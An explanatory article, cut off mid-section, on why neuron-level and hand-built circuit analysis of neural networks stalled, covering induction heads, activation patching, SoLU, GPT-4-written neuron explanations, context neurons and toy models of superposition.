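# Why neuron-level and hand-built circuit analysis stalled before interpretability turned to dictionary learning

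## Neurons, features and circuits: what researchers were trying to read

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Developers design the training process that sets a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but they do not write the procedures the network follows. Researchers try to work back from the weights to a procedure that a person can understand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

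Around 2022 and 2023, much interpretability work on language models took one of two forms. Some researchers tried to interpret single neurons, which are among the smallest units of a network. Others traced by hand the set of components behind one behaviour, which they called a circuit. Both approaches ran into trouble, for different reasons, and by late 2023 many in the field had turned to sparse dictionary learning, which learns a new set of units from a network's internal activity. Researchers disagree about whether the older work had stalled, and some of its problems are less closely linked to the turn to dictionary learning than others.

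### Inside a transformer

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that became a standard one for researchers to study, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

Given the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. The stream does no processing itself, so at any depth it is the starting value plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no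 particular reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything.

Each layer begins with its attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. The right word after "in" depends on "Eiffel Tower", and only the heads can carry that information forward. A head multiplies the vector x at each position by a matrix W_V, mixes the results across positions in proportions set by its attention pattern A, and multiplies the mixture by a second matrix W_O before adding it to the stream:

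output at position i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

A separate calculation produces the attention pattern. The head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, and attends most strongly to the positions whose keys best match the current position's query. The query and key matrices therefore determine where the head takes information from, and another pair of matrices what information it carries.

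The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, comes after the attention heads and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Each neuron has one activation value at each token, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture singles out neurons as units, which it does not do for the coordinates of the stream. This gave researchers some grounds for hoping that a neuron would stand for something. The hope mattered because MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

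After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another function then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often work with the logit difference between two candidate answers, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

### Features, and two meanings of "circuit"

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group then at OpenAI, proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, or weighted combinations of neurons. If **a** is the list of activations in a layer and **d** is a feature's direction, the dot product **d** · **a** gives the strength of the feature on that input. A single neuron is the special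 case where **d** has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Whether features line up with single neurons has to be tested empirically, and the essay already reported exceptions, called polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

The word "circuit" changed meaning between 2020 and 2022. For Olah and colleagues, a circuit is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. In practice the nodes were often individual neurons, but only because those neurons seemed to be features. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the nonprofit lab Redwood Research, also defines a circuit as a subgraph, but one whose nodes are model components such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings. The paper describes this definition as coarser than the earlier one. The circuit it describes in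 GPT-2 small consists of 26 attention heads.

A researcher can interpret a weight when the features at both ends are known. For example, a large positive weight between a wheel detector and a car detector means that wheels count as evidence for cars. A whole attention head is harder to interpret because it usually works in 64 or 128 dimensions, enough to carry several features at once. A researcher can therefore establish that a head matters to a behaviour without knowing everything it transmits.

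The two kinds of circuit also had different weak points. A circuit made of features needs an understandable unit at every node, and a polysemantic neuron is not one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), looking back at the original project, calls such neurons a roadblock for neuron-based circuit analysis. A circuit made of attention heads can avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments and left closer study of them for later.

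### The programme of 2020 and 2021

Researchers planned to take a network apart into pieces a person could understand, then build back up from there. *Zoom In* proposed studying neurons and even single weights the way a biologist studies cells, and considered what might emerge if people spent thousands of hours on it. The paper conceded that statements about circuits are far narrower than statements about what a model does, but said that with enough effort it should be possible to break statements about models down into statements about circuits. It also said that small circuits should give the field a solid footing because claims about them can be proved wrong, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The paper conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different models, which would make a catalogue of one network useful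 for studying the next, but acknowledged that its evidence for this was only anecdotal.

They studied InceptionV1, a vision model that sorts photographs into categories. Distill, the online journal that published the project's articles, said the model had around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one. A later review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. The early programme more or less used the parts that the architecture already supplied, its neurons. The review calls that approach naive, but it was a natural place to start, and neuroscience also had a tradition of treating the single neuron as the basic unit.

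The showpiece was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each respond to curved edges at a preferred angle and together cover the full circle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one of them closely in *Curve Detectors*. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on them, and his labels separated cleanly by activation level. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which drove neurons in the family to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. But the neuron fires on about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases did not look like curves to him. When the team weighted each case by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors and to subtle curves that a person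 misses.

The follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), read the curve-detecting algorithm off the weights and then built an artificial network from scratch based on the same ideas. The hand-made neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Few interpretability results had passed such a demanding test. But the team had chosen curves partly because they are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that everyone already accepted, and partly because artificial curves are easy to draw. The result was therefore weak evidence about neurons deep in a network, and weaker evidence about language models.

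A prominent example of circuit analysis in language models came in December 2021 from Elhage and colleagues, who studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the two-layer models, they found attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text, which they named induction heads. If token A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, the head raises the score of B.

The mechanism needs two heads in successive layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B also holds information about A. In the second layer, the induction head uses this information to compute its keys. When A appears again, its query matches the key at B's position, and the head attends there and copies B into the prediction. A single layer cannot do this because the second step depends on the output of the first.

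To test the account, the team fed a model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, so that knowing which words usually follow which would not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The team later found that a software bug had distorted one diagram and that some of the heads also relied on another head covering the last several tokens, but neither finding overturned the core mechanism. They also reported seeing many induction heads in large models, assembled in the same way.

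This algorithm, found in the weights of a language model and explained from end to end, made the larger ambition look reasonable. But Elhage and colleagues had removed the MLP layers partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them. They wrote that the clearest way forward would require neurons that people can interpret individually, and they had found few.

### Ablation and activation patching

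Researchers have to find the relevant components of a network before they can explain them, and they do this by changing something inside the model and observing the effect on its output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such interventions, credits a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues with popularising the approach through a method that scored neurons and attention heads by causal importance.

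The simplest intervention is ablation, or knockout, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because 0 is arbitrary and later components may depend on the usual value. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies between inputs and keeps what is constant.

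Ablation can show that a component matters without showing why. Removing a head might spoil the answer "Paris" because the head carries the identity of the landmark, or because it registers that the text is in English. Activation patching helps separate these explanations by comparing two inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the second and records the output. A third run repeats the second sentence, but replaces one component's activation with the saved value from the first. If this shifts the output towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. On the usual scale, 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means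 that it fully restored the first run's logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Repeating the third run for each component in turn maps where the information travels.

Such a map covers only the difference between the two sentences. Both are in English and both call for a place, so a component that handles either of these shared properties will not show up, even if it is necessary.

The direction of the patch matters too, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Restoring an activation in the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the answer back, while corrupting it in the original run tests whether the component is necessary. If the answer depends on components A and B together, restoring just one has no effect, so a researcher who only restores single components will overlook both. Corrupting either one would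 change the answer. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting just one changes nothing because the other still produces the answer.

The choice of altered sentence can also change the result. Earlier work on factual recall had added random noise to the subject's embedding, whereas Zhang and Nanda replace the subject with another landmark. When they tried both methods in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable with the swap. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use, but call their evidence tentative. Patching is a causal experiment, but its results depend on details that researchers before 2023 had each chosen in their own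 way.

### Order of events, 2020 to 2023

- March 2020: Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In*, with features as the nodes of circuits.
- December 2021: Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads in small transformers without MLPs.
- September 2022: Anthropic researchers publish *Toy Models of Superposition*, on how a network can store more features than it has dimensions.
- November 2022: Wang and colleagues post their circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small.
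- December 2022: Redwood Research publishes causal scrubbing, a test for circuit explanations.
- December 2022: Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, post an interim report on recovering features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that carry out dictionary learning.
- September 2023: Cunningham and colleagues report interpretable features from sparse autoencoders trained on language models.
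- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic publish *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applies the method to a one-layer transformer.

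## Reading single neurons in language models

By the end of 2021, Anthropic's researchers could explain some attention heads from end to end, but they had made little progress on MLP neurons. Over the next two years, several groups tried to interpret those neurons directly, at first by hand and later with GPT-4. They found some neurons with a fairly clear meaning, but closer testing did not support the apparent meaning of many others.

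### The top-activation method

To interpret a neuron, a researcher usually runs the model over a large collection of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and looks for what the ten or twenty passages with the highest activations share. If they all mention music, she guesses that the neuron detects music. She should then test the guess on other passages, checking that the neuron activates on those about music and not on the rest. She can also multiply the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to estimate which next tokens the neuron makes more likely, and these should fit the guess.

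Guessing what a neuron does is faster than testing the guess. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that verifying the curve detectors took two papers. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so any survey of a whole model has to rely on something close to first impressions.

A researcher who reads only a neuron's strongest activations misses what it does the rest of the time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the second layer of a 70-million-parameter model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its top 20 examples were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only that list would think the neuron responded to a fragment of German. The list also gives little evidence of cases where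 the pattern is present but the neuron stays quiet, because the researcher sees such a case only if it happens to be in the same passage as a strong activation.

That neuron is polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues thought polysemanticity was especially severe in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such a neuron might track a single property that people have no word for. Elhage and colleagues could not rule this out in general, but they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated features together. The leading explanation for this grouping is superposition, in which a layer stores more features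 than it has neurons.

Listing all four kinds of input as the neuron's meaning would be accurate but of little use for tracing a circuit. A large weight from this neuron to the next component could mean that the component uses information about citations or about Korean text, and a researcher cannot tell which from the weight alone.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

The choice of text also shapes the guess. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) noticed this while studying BERT, a Google language model that turns sentences into vectors for use in other tasks. They took the final-layer vector at the marker BERT adds to the start of each input and treated each of its 768 coordinates as a neuron.

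Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three datasets, but the three meanings were unrelated. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most strongly included several about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported a historical event. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled things out of pockets and briefcases.

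To find out how common this was, the team drew 624,712 sentences from four datasets and gave annotators sets of ten. Some sets held the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron or for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and others held sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top activations or random ones. Two annotators read each set, and both found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, 27 of the 33 random directions and 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the datasets, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

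If a random direction in activation space yields a readable pattern as often as a neuron does, then a readable pattern is poor evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the patterns mainly to the geometry of the space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and resemble one another. Each of the four datasets also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest out in a given direction in one dataset may therefore have nothing in common with those in another. The number of patterns reported also depended on the annotator, ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

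They still found some evidence of meaningful directions in BERT. They counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's axis. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some directions seem to track a word consistently, but a reader would struggle to identify them from a neuron's top ten sentences.

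It is less certain how far the result carries over to MLP neurons, because the BERT coordinates come from the model's output vector and each one summarises a whole sentence. But Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar in an MLP, where the neuron with the German fragments looked quite different on a smaller sample of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues for exempting neurons that promote a particular next token, on the grounds that they should behave consistently whatever the subject. The paper draws its test prompts from a corpus that mixes many sources, which follows the advice of Bolukbasi and colleagues to test every interpretation on more than one dataset.

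### Training a model to have readable neurons

Elhage and colleagues tried to change the neurons themselves. In June 2022 they proposed replacing GeLU, the usual choice for the MLP's nonlinear function (its activation function). Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the neurons, and softmax turns that list into positive shares that add up to 1. The function multiplies each input by its share, so large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The team therefore hoped that training would push features to line up with single neurons.

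With the new function alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The team made up the difference by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, right after the function.

They then compared ordinary and modified models at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64, with 60 neurons from each model. The evaluators, who had helped write the paper, typically saw 20 passages for a neuron and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They did not know which kind of model the neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, the share they judged interpretable rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the modified ones. At 64 layers, or roughly 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The team did not know why the gain shrank, but suggested that neurons in larger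 models might represent subtler concepts that take longer to recognise.

About two-thirds of the neurons in ordinary transformers therefore failed a fairly lenient test. One of the three annotators, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, passed only about 20% of the neurons.

The team did find more readable neurons in the modified models. These included three early-layer neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a middle-layer neuron for numbers that count people. In the one-layer model, they found a neuron for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of ordinary English words, as expected for a base64 neuron.

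However, the LayerNorm could undo some of SoLU's effect. When SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, and no neuron-aligned feature is active at the same time, the LayerNorm scales the whole vector back up, so the feature still reaches the rest of the network. To look for this, one author took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the two words after the LayerNorm than before it. He did this informally and without blinding, but he thought the effect was too large to be an artefact. Although SoLU made some neurons easier to read, the team suspected that many features had become harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly believe they had seen everything.

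They later lost confidence in the measure too. In a note added after publication, they wrote that consistent top activations are probably not a good sign that a neuron is monosemantic overall, at least once researchers start optimising for that consistency. By October 2023 Bricken and colleagues had given up on removing polysemanticity through architecture. They had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still mixed features. A model often predicts better when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one cleanly and ignores the rest.

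### GPT-4 as the reader

OpenAI took on the amount of labour involved. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Their procedure automates the top-activation method and adds a score, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe:

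1. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 texts. GPT-4 receives the 20 on which the neuron was most active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 receives the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token without seeing the real values.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

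The team also devised a causal score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed, and compared that with the change from replacing the activations with their average. The causal score takes much more computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, meaning that by GPT-4's own estimate the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers, and fell sharply as the team moved to larger models, which it eventually hoped to interpret.

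A low score can mean that GPT-4 is poor at explaining neurons, or that the neuron has no short description. GPT-4 was certainly part of the problem, because people wrote better explanations. But the team also started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, while the neurons in that layer averaged 0.147. Some of this gain was inevitable, since the team had optimised the directions for the same kind of score. Even so, it suggests that GPT-4 could describe a neuron or direction quite well if it was easy to describe.

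The highest-scoring explanations were less reliable than their scores implied. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and sampled 300 of them. For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the strings it fired on fitted the explanation. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons.

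A neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labelled as responding to colours, fired on violet and pink but not on magenta.

The scoring method made such errors hard to detect. Each score used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but carries the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" would reveal it. If a fraction p of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

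1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, the method would miss the error about 99.5% of the time, so it favours explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" covers every activation, but it also covers many cases where the feature does not fire. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI authors, had already noticed during the project that the explanations were too broad.

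Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only to describe a neuron's strongest activations. This is part of why their test was stricter. But explaining a circuit requires describing the weak activations too, since the next layer also receives them.

Their second test was causal. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers replaced the activations of selected neurons with the values they take when the prompt names the year 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests on concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, using the GPT-4 explanations to select the neurons. On most tasks, the selected neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. The exception was numbers, where the effect was larger but still modest.

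Neurons chosen by the simpler rule of how well their activation tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect. The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered to these tasks, but the explanations were poor at finding them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but that still meant hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This makes a single neuron a poor place to intervene, but it doesn't prove that single neurons are meaningless, because a neuron might carry the right information while others carry it as well.

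After these two studies, the amount of human labour required no longer convincingly explained the lack of progress with neurons. OpenAI had shown that a model could write and score a label for every neuron in another model, and researchers later reused the approach for dictionary features, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts. But faster labelling did not make the neurons simpler, and OpenAI listed polysemantic neurons among the cases where a short explanation might be impossible. Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons were not the best unit for understanding causal effects, though some researchers reopened that question in 2025 and 2026.

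### The French neuron

Some neurons did much better than this. Gurnee and colleagues, who published in the same month as the OpenAI team, started with a feature and searched for the neurons that represented it. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's activations, and limited each probe to at most k neurons. Setting k to 1 picks out the single neuron that best separates, for instance, French text from everything else. They ran these probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

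In the early layers, researchers mostly found polysemantic neurons, such as one that fired on "prime factors" among other things. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to track one general property of the surrounding text. One neuron fired on French, another on US patent documents, and another on code in the programming language Go. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but the Go neuron fired on it only in Go.

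They also set these neurons to zero and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and barely changed it on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The effect may be smaller because the larger model spreads the computation over more neurons.

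Gurnee and colleagues thought the context neurons were probably monosemantic but stressed that this was extremely difficult to prove. A researcher would need to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for exceptions, because a random sample could miss a rare second meaning. Some exceptions were already known. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stopped firing inside comments.

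Another of their neurons had a misleadingly high score. When they probed for the titles of scientific papers, it scored above 0.95 on F1, but titles made up less than half of the cases in which it fired. The rest were section headings, which rarely appeared among the randomly chosen counterexamples. Their neurons for different kinds of athlete also turned out to respond to sports in general, except for the hockey neuron, which appeared to respond to Canada.

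Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated the French neuron in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Nanda, a co-author of the probing study, cited the neuron as evidence that models have a structure people can understand. The sceptical side replied that it might do something inexplicable, but only on French text. A model could contain many neurons that look roughly like French detectors, and they probably wouldn't all do the same job. Each would then do something more specific, and the label "French" would leave out much of what makes it useful to the model.

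A researcher could test this objection by using the label to predict the neuron's activation on each input, subtracting the prediction from the real value, and checking whether the remainder still helps the model. If it does, the label has missed something the model uses. The ablation results do not answer the objection, because they show that the neuron matters on French text but not what it contributes there. Ablating a neuron for one particular French construction would also raise the loss on French without affecting the loss on English.

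Nanda largely agreed. He said his team had not tried very hard to establish that the neuron fires only on French, since they had studied it on European Parliament proceedings, not a broader corpus. He added that there were several French neurons, some far more important than others. He still considered the neuron good evidence of more structure than a random model would have. His opponent accepted that, but wanted much higher standards for what counts as an explanation.

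## Superposition as the explanation for uninterpretable neurons

By mid-2022 researchers had found many polysemantic neurons, but nobody knew under what conditions a network would produce them. Several papers had suggested superposition as the cause without clearly demonstrating it. That September, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks trained on artificial data whose features the team knew in advance.

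### The toy model

The artificial data imitate the activations of a much larger network with one neuron for every feature. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity seemed realistic to the team because most tokens in a text don't, for example, refer to Martin Luther King. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

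h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that carries feature i in the hidden layer. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, so the network reads a feature along the same direction on which it writes it. The vector b holds a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance I_i:

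L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

A feature's importance represents how much it would help a real model. A floppy-ear detector, for instance, is very important to a classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

In one experiment the network had five hidden dimensions for 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented the five most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As features became sparser, it began to store extra features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. When features were very sparse, no stored feature had a dimension to itself. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five features at every level of sparsity.

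Elhage and colleagues explain this through two opposing terms in the loss. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows as their directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU removes some of this interference. If only one feature is active and its direction has a negative dot product with another's, the other feature's output would be negative, so the ReLU sets it to 0, which is correct. When features are sparse enough, most inputs with any active features have only one, and this case dominates the loss.

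### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that three features share two neurons, along the directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). These point to the corners of a triangle, an arrangement that also appeared in the trained toy models. With b set to 0 and each active feature at strength 1, the network does the following:

| Active features | Neurons 1 and 2 | Output before ReLU | Output after ReLU |
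|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.87, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Neuron 2 activates at 0.5 for both feature 1 and feature 2. If feature 1 is Korean text and feature 2 is HTTP requests, a researcher who lists the passages that activate this neuron will find both and call it polysemantic. But the features are still distinct because they point in different directions, and the network can separate them by reading along those directions instead of along the neuron's axis.

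The directions overlap. The dot product of the first two is (0.87 × −0.87) + (0.5 × 0.5), or about −0.5, so when feature 1 is active alone, the reading for feature 2 is about −0.5. The ReLU sets this negative value to zero, and the network recovers feature 1 exactly.

When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each subtracts half its strength from the other's reading, so both readings are 0.5 instead of 1. The ReLU cannot correct this because it leaves positive values unchanged. If feature 2 had a strength of only 0.4, its reading would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the ReLU would set it to 0. When all three features are equally active, they cancel out and produce the same hidden activations as an input with no active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and evidence, points out that no decoder could then recover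 them.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p independently of the others. A network that gives two features a neuron each and always outputs 0 for the third has an expected squared error of p. For the triangle, the error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which gives

1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

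At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is about 0.00015, or 66 times smaller than the error from dropping a feature. At p = 0.5, sharing gives an error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for dropping a feature. Sharing gives the smaller error when p is below about 0.46.

The word "neuron" is a little loose here, since the hidden layer of this toy model has no nonlinear function and nothing favours its two axes over any others. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained further networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, including one that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, some neurons became polysemantic while others in the same layer, mostly those for the most important features, stayed monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights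 for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron would appear to reflect one feature and the weaker ones several, a pattern researchers had often found in language models.

### A defined problem and three remedies

Previously, a researcher who could not make sense of a neuron had little way of knowing whether she had missed the concept it represented or was looking at the wrong unit of analysis. The toy model showed how a network could have clear features and still have unreadable neurons. It also gave a reason to expect this in language models, where many features must be extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain information about people with only modest public presences, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

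The team also said what would count as solving the problem: any method that allows a researcher to list all of a network's features. With such a list, she could describe an activation in terms of pure features and make sense of the weights between them. The team hoped that this would eventually support claims that a model has no circuit for, say, deliberate deception. They saw three ways to get there:

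- **Create models without superposition.** In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations achieves this at the cost of a higher loss. Anthropic's softmax linear unit had been an attempt to move real models in this direction.
- **Find an overcomplete basis afterwards.** The researcher leaves the model alone and looks for a set of directions, more numerous than the neurons, that describes how it stores its features.
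- **Combine the two.** The developer changes the model so that it has less superposition, or so that its features are easier to find, and the researcher then looks for the directions.

The second remedy is dictionary learning, which the team described as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. They expected it to be hard in practice because nobody would know how many features to look for, and because a large language model would require factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into something perhaps a thousand times larger.

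The team published this proposal two months before Wang and colleagues posted their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, so disappointment with large hand-built circuits cannot have prompted it. The only circuits they used in their argument were the neuron-based ones from 2020, which they thought had been readable because the neurons were not polysemantic.

Some effects of superposition on circuits remain after the features are found. In the three-feature example, the entry of WᵀW that connects features 1 and 2 is −0.5. This is only a by-product of the features sharing two neurons, although it looks as though one feature suppresses the other. Anthropic researchers call such entries interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as a central issue for explaining a model's circuits in general, not just its behaviour on one input.

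### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, a paper written largely at Redwood Research, asked which features a network should store together. They measure a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

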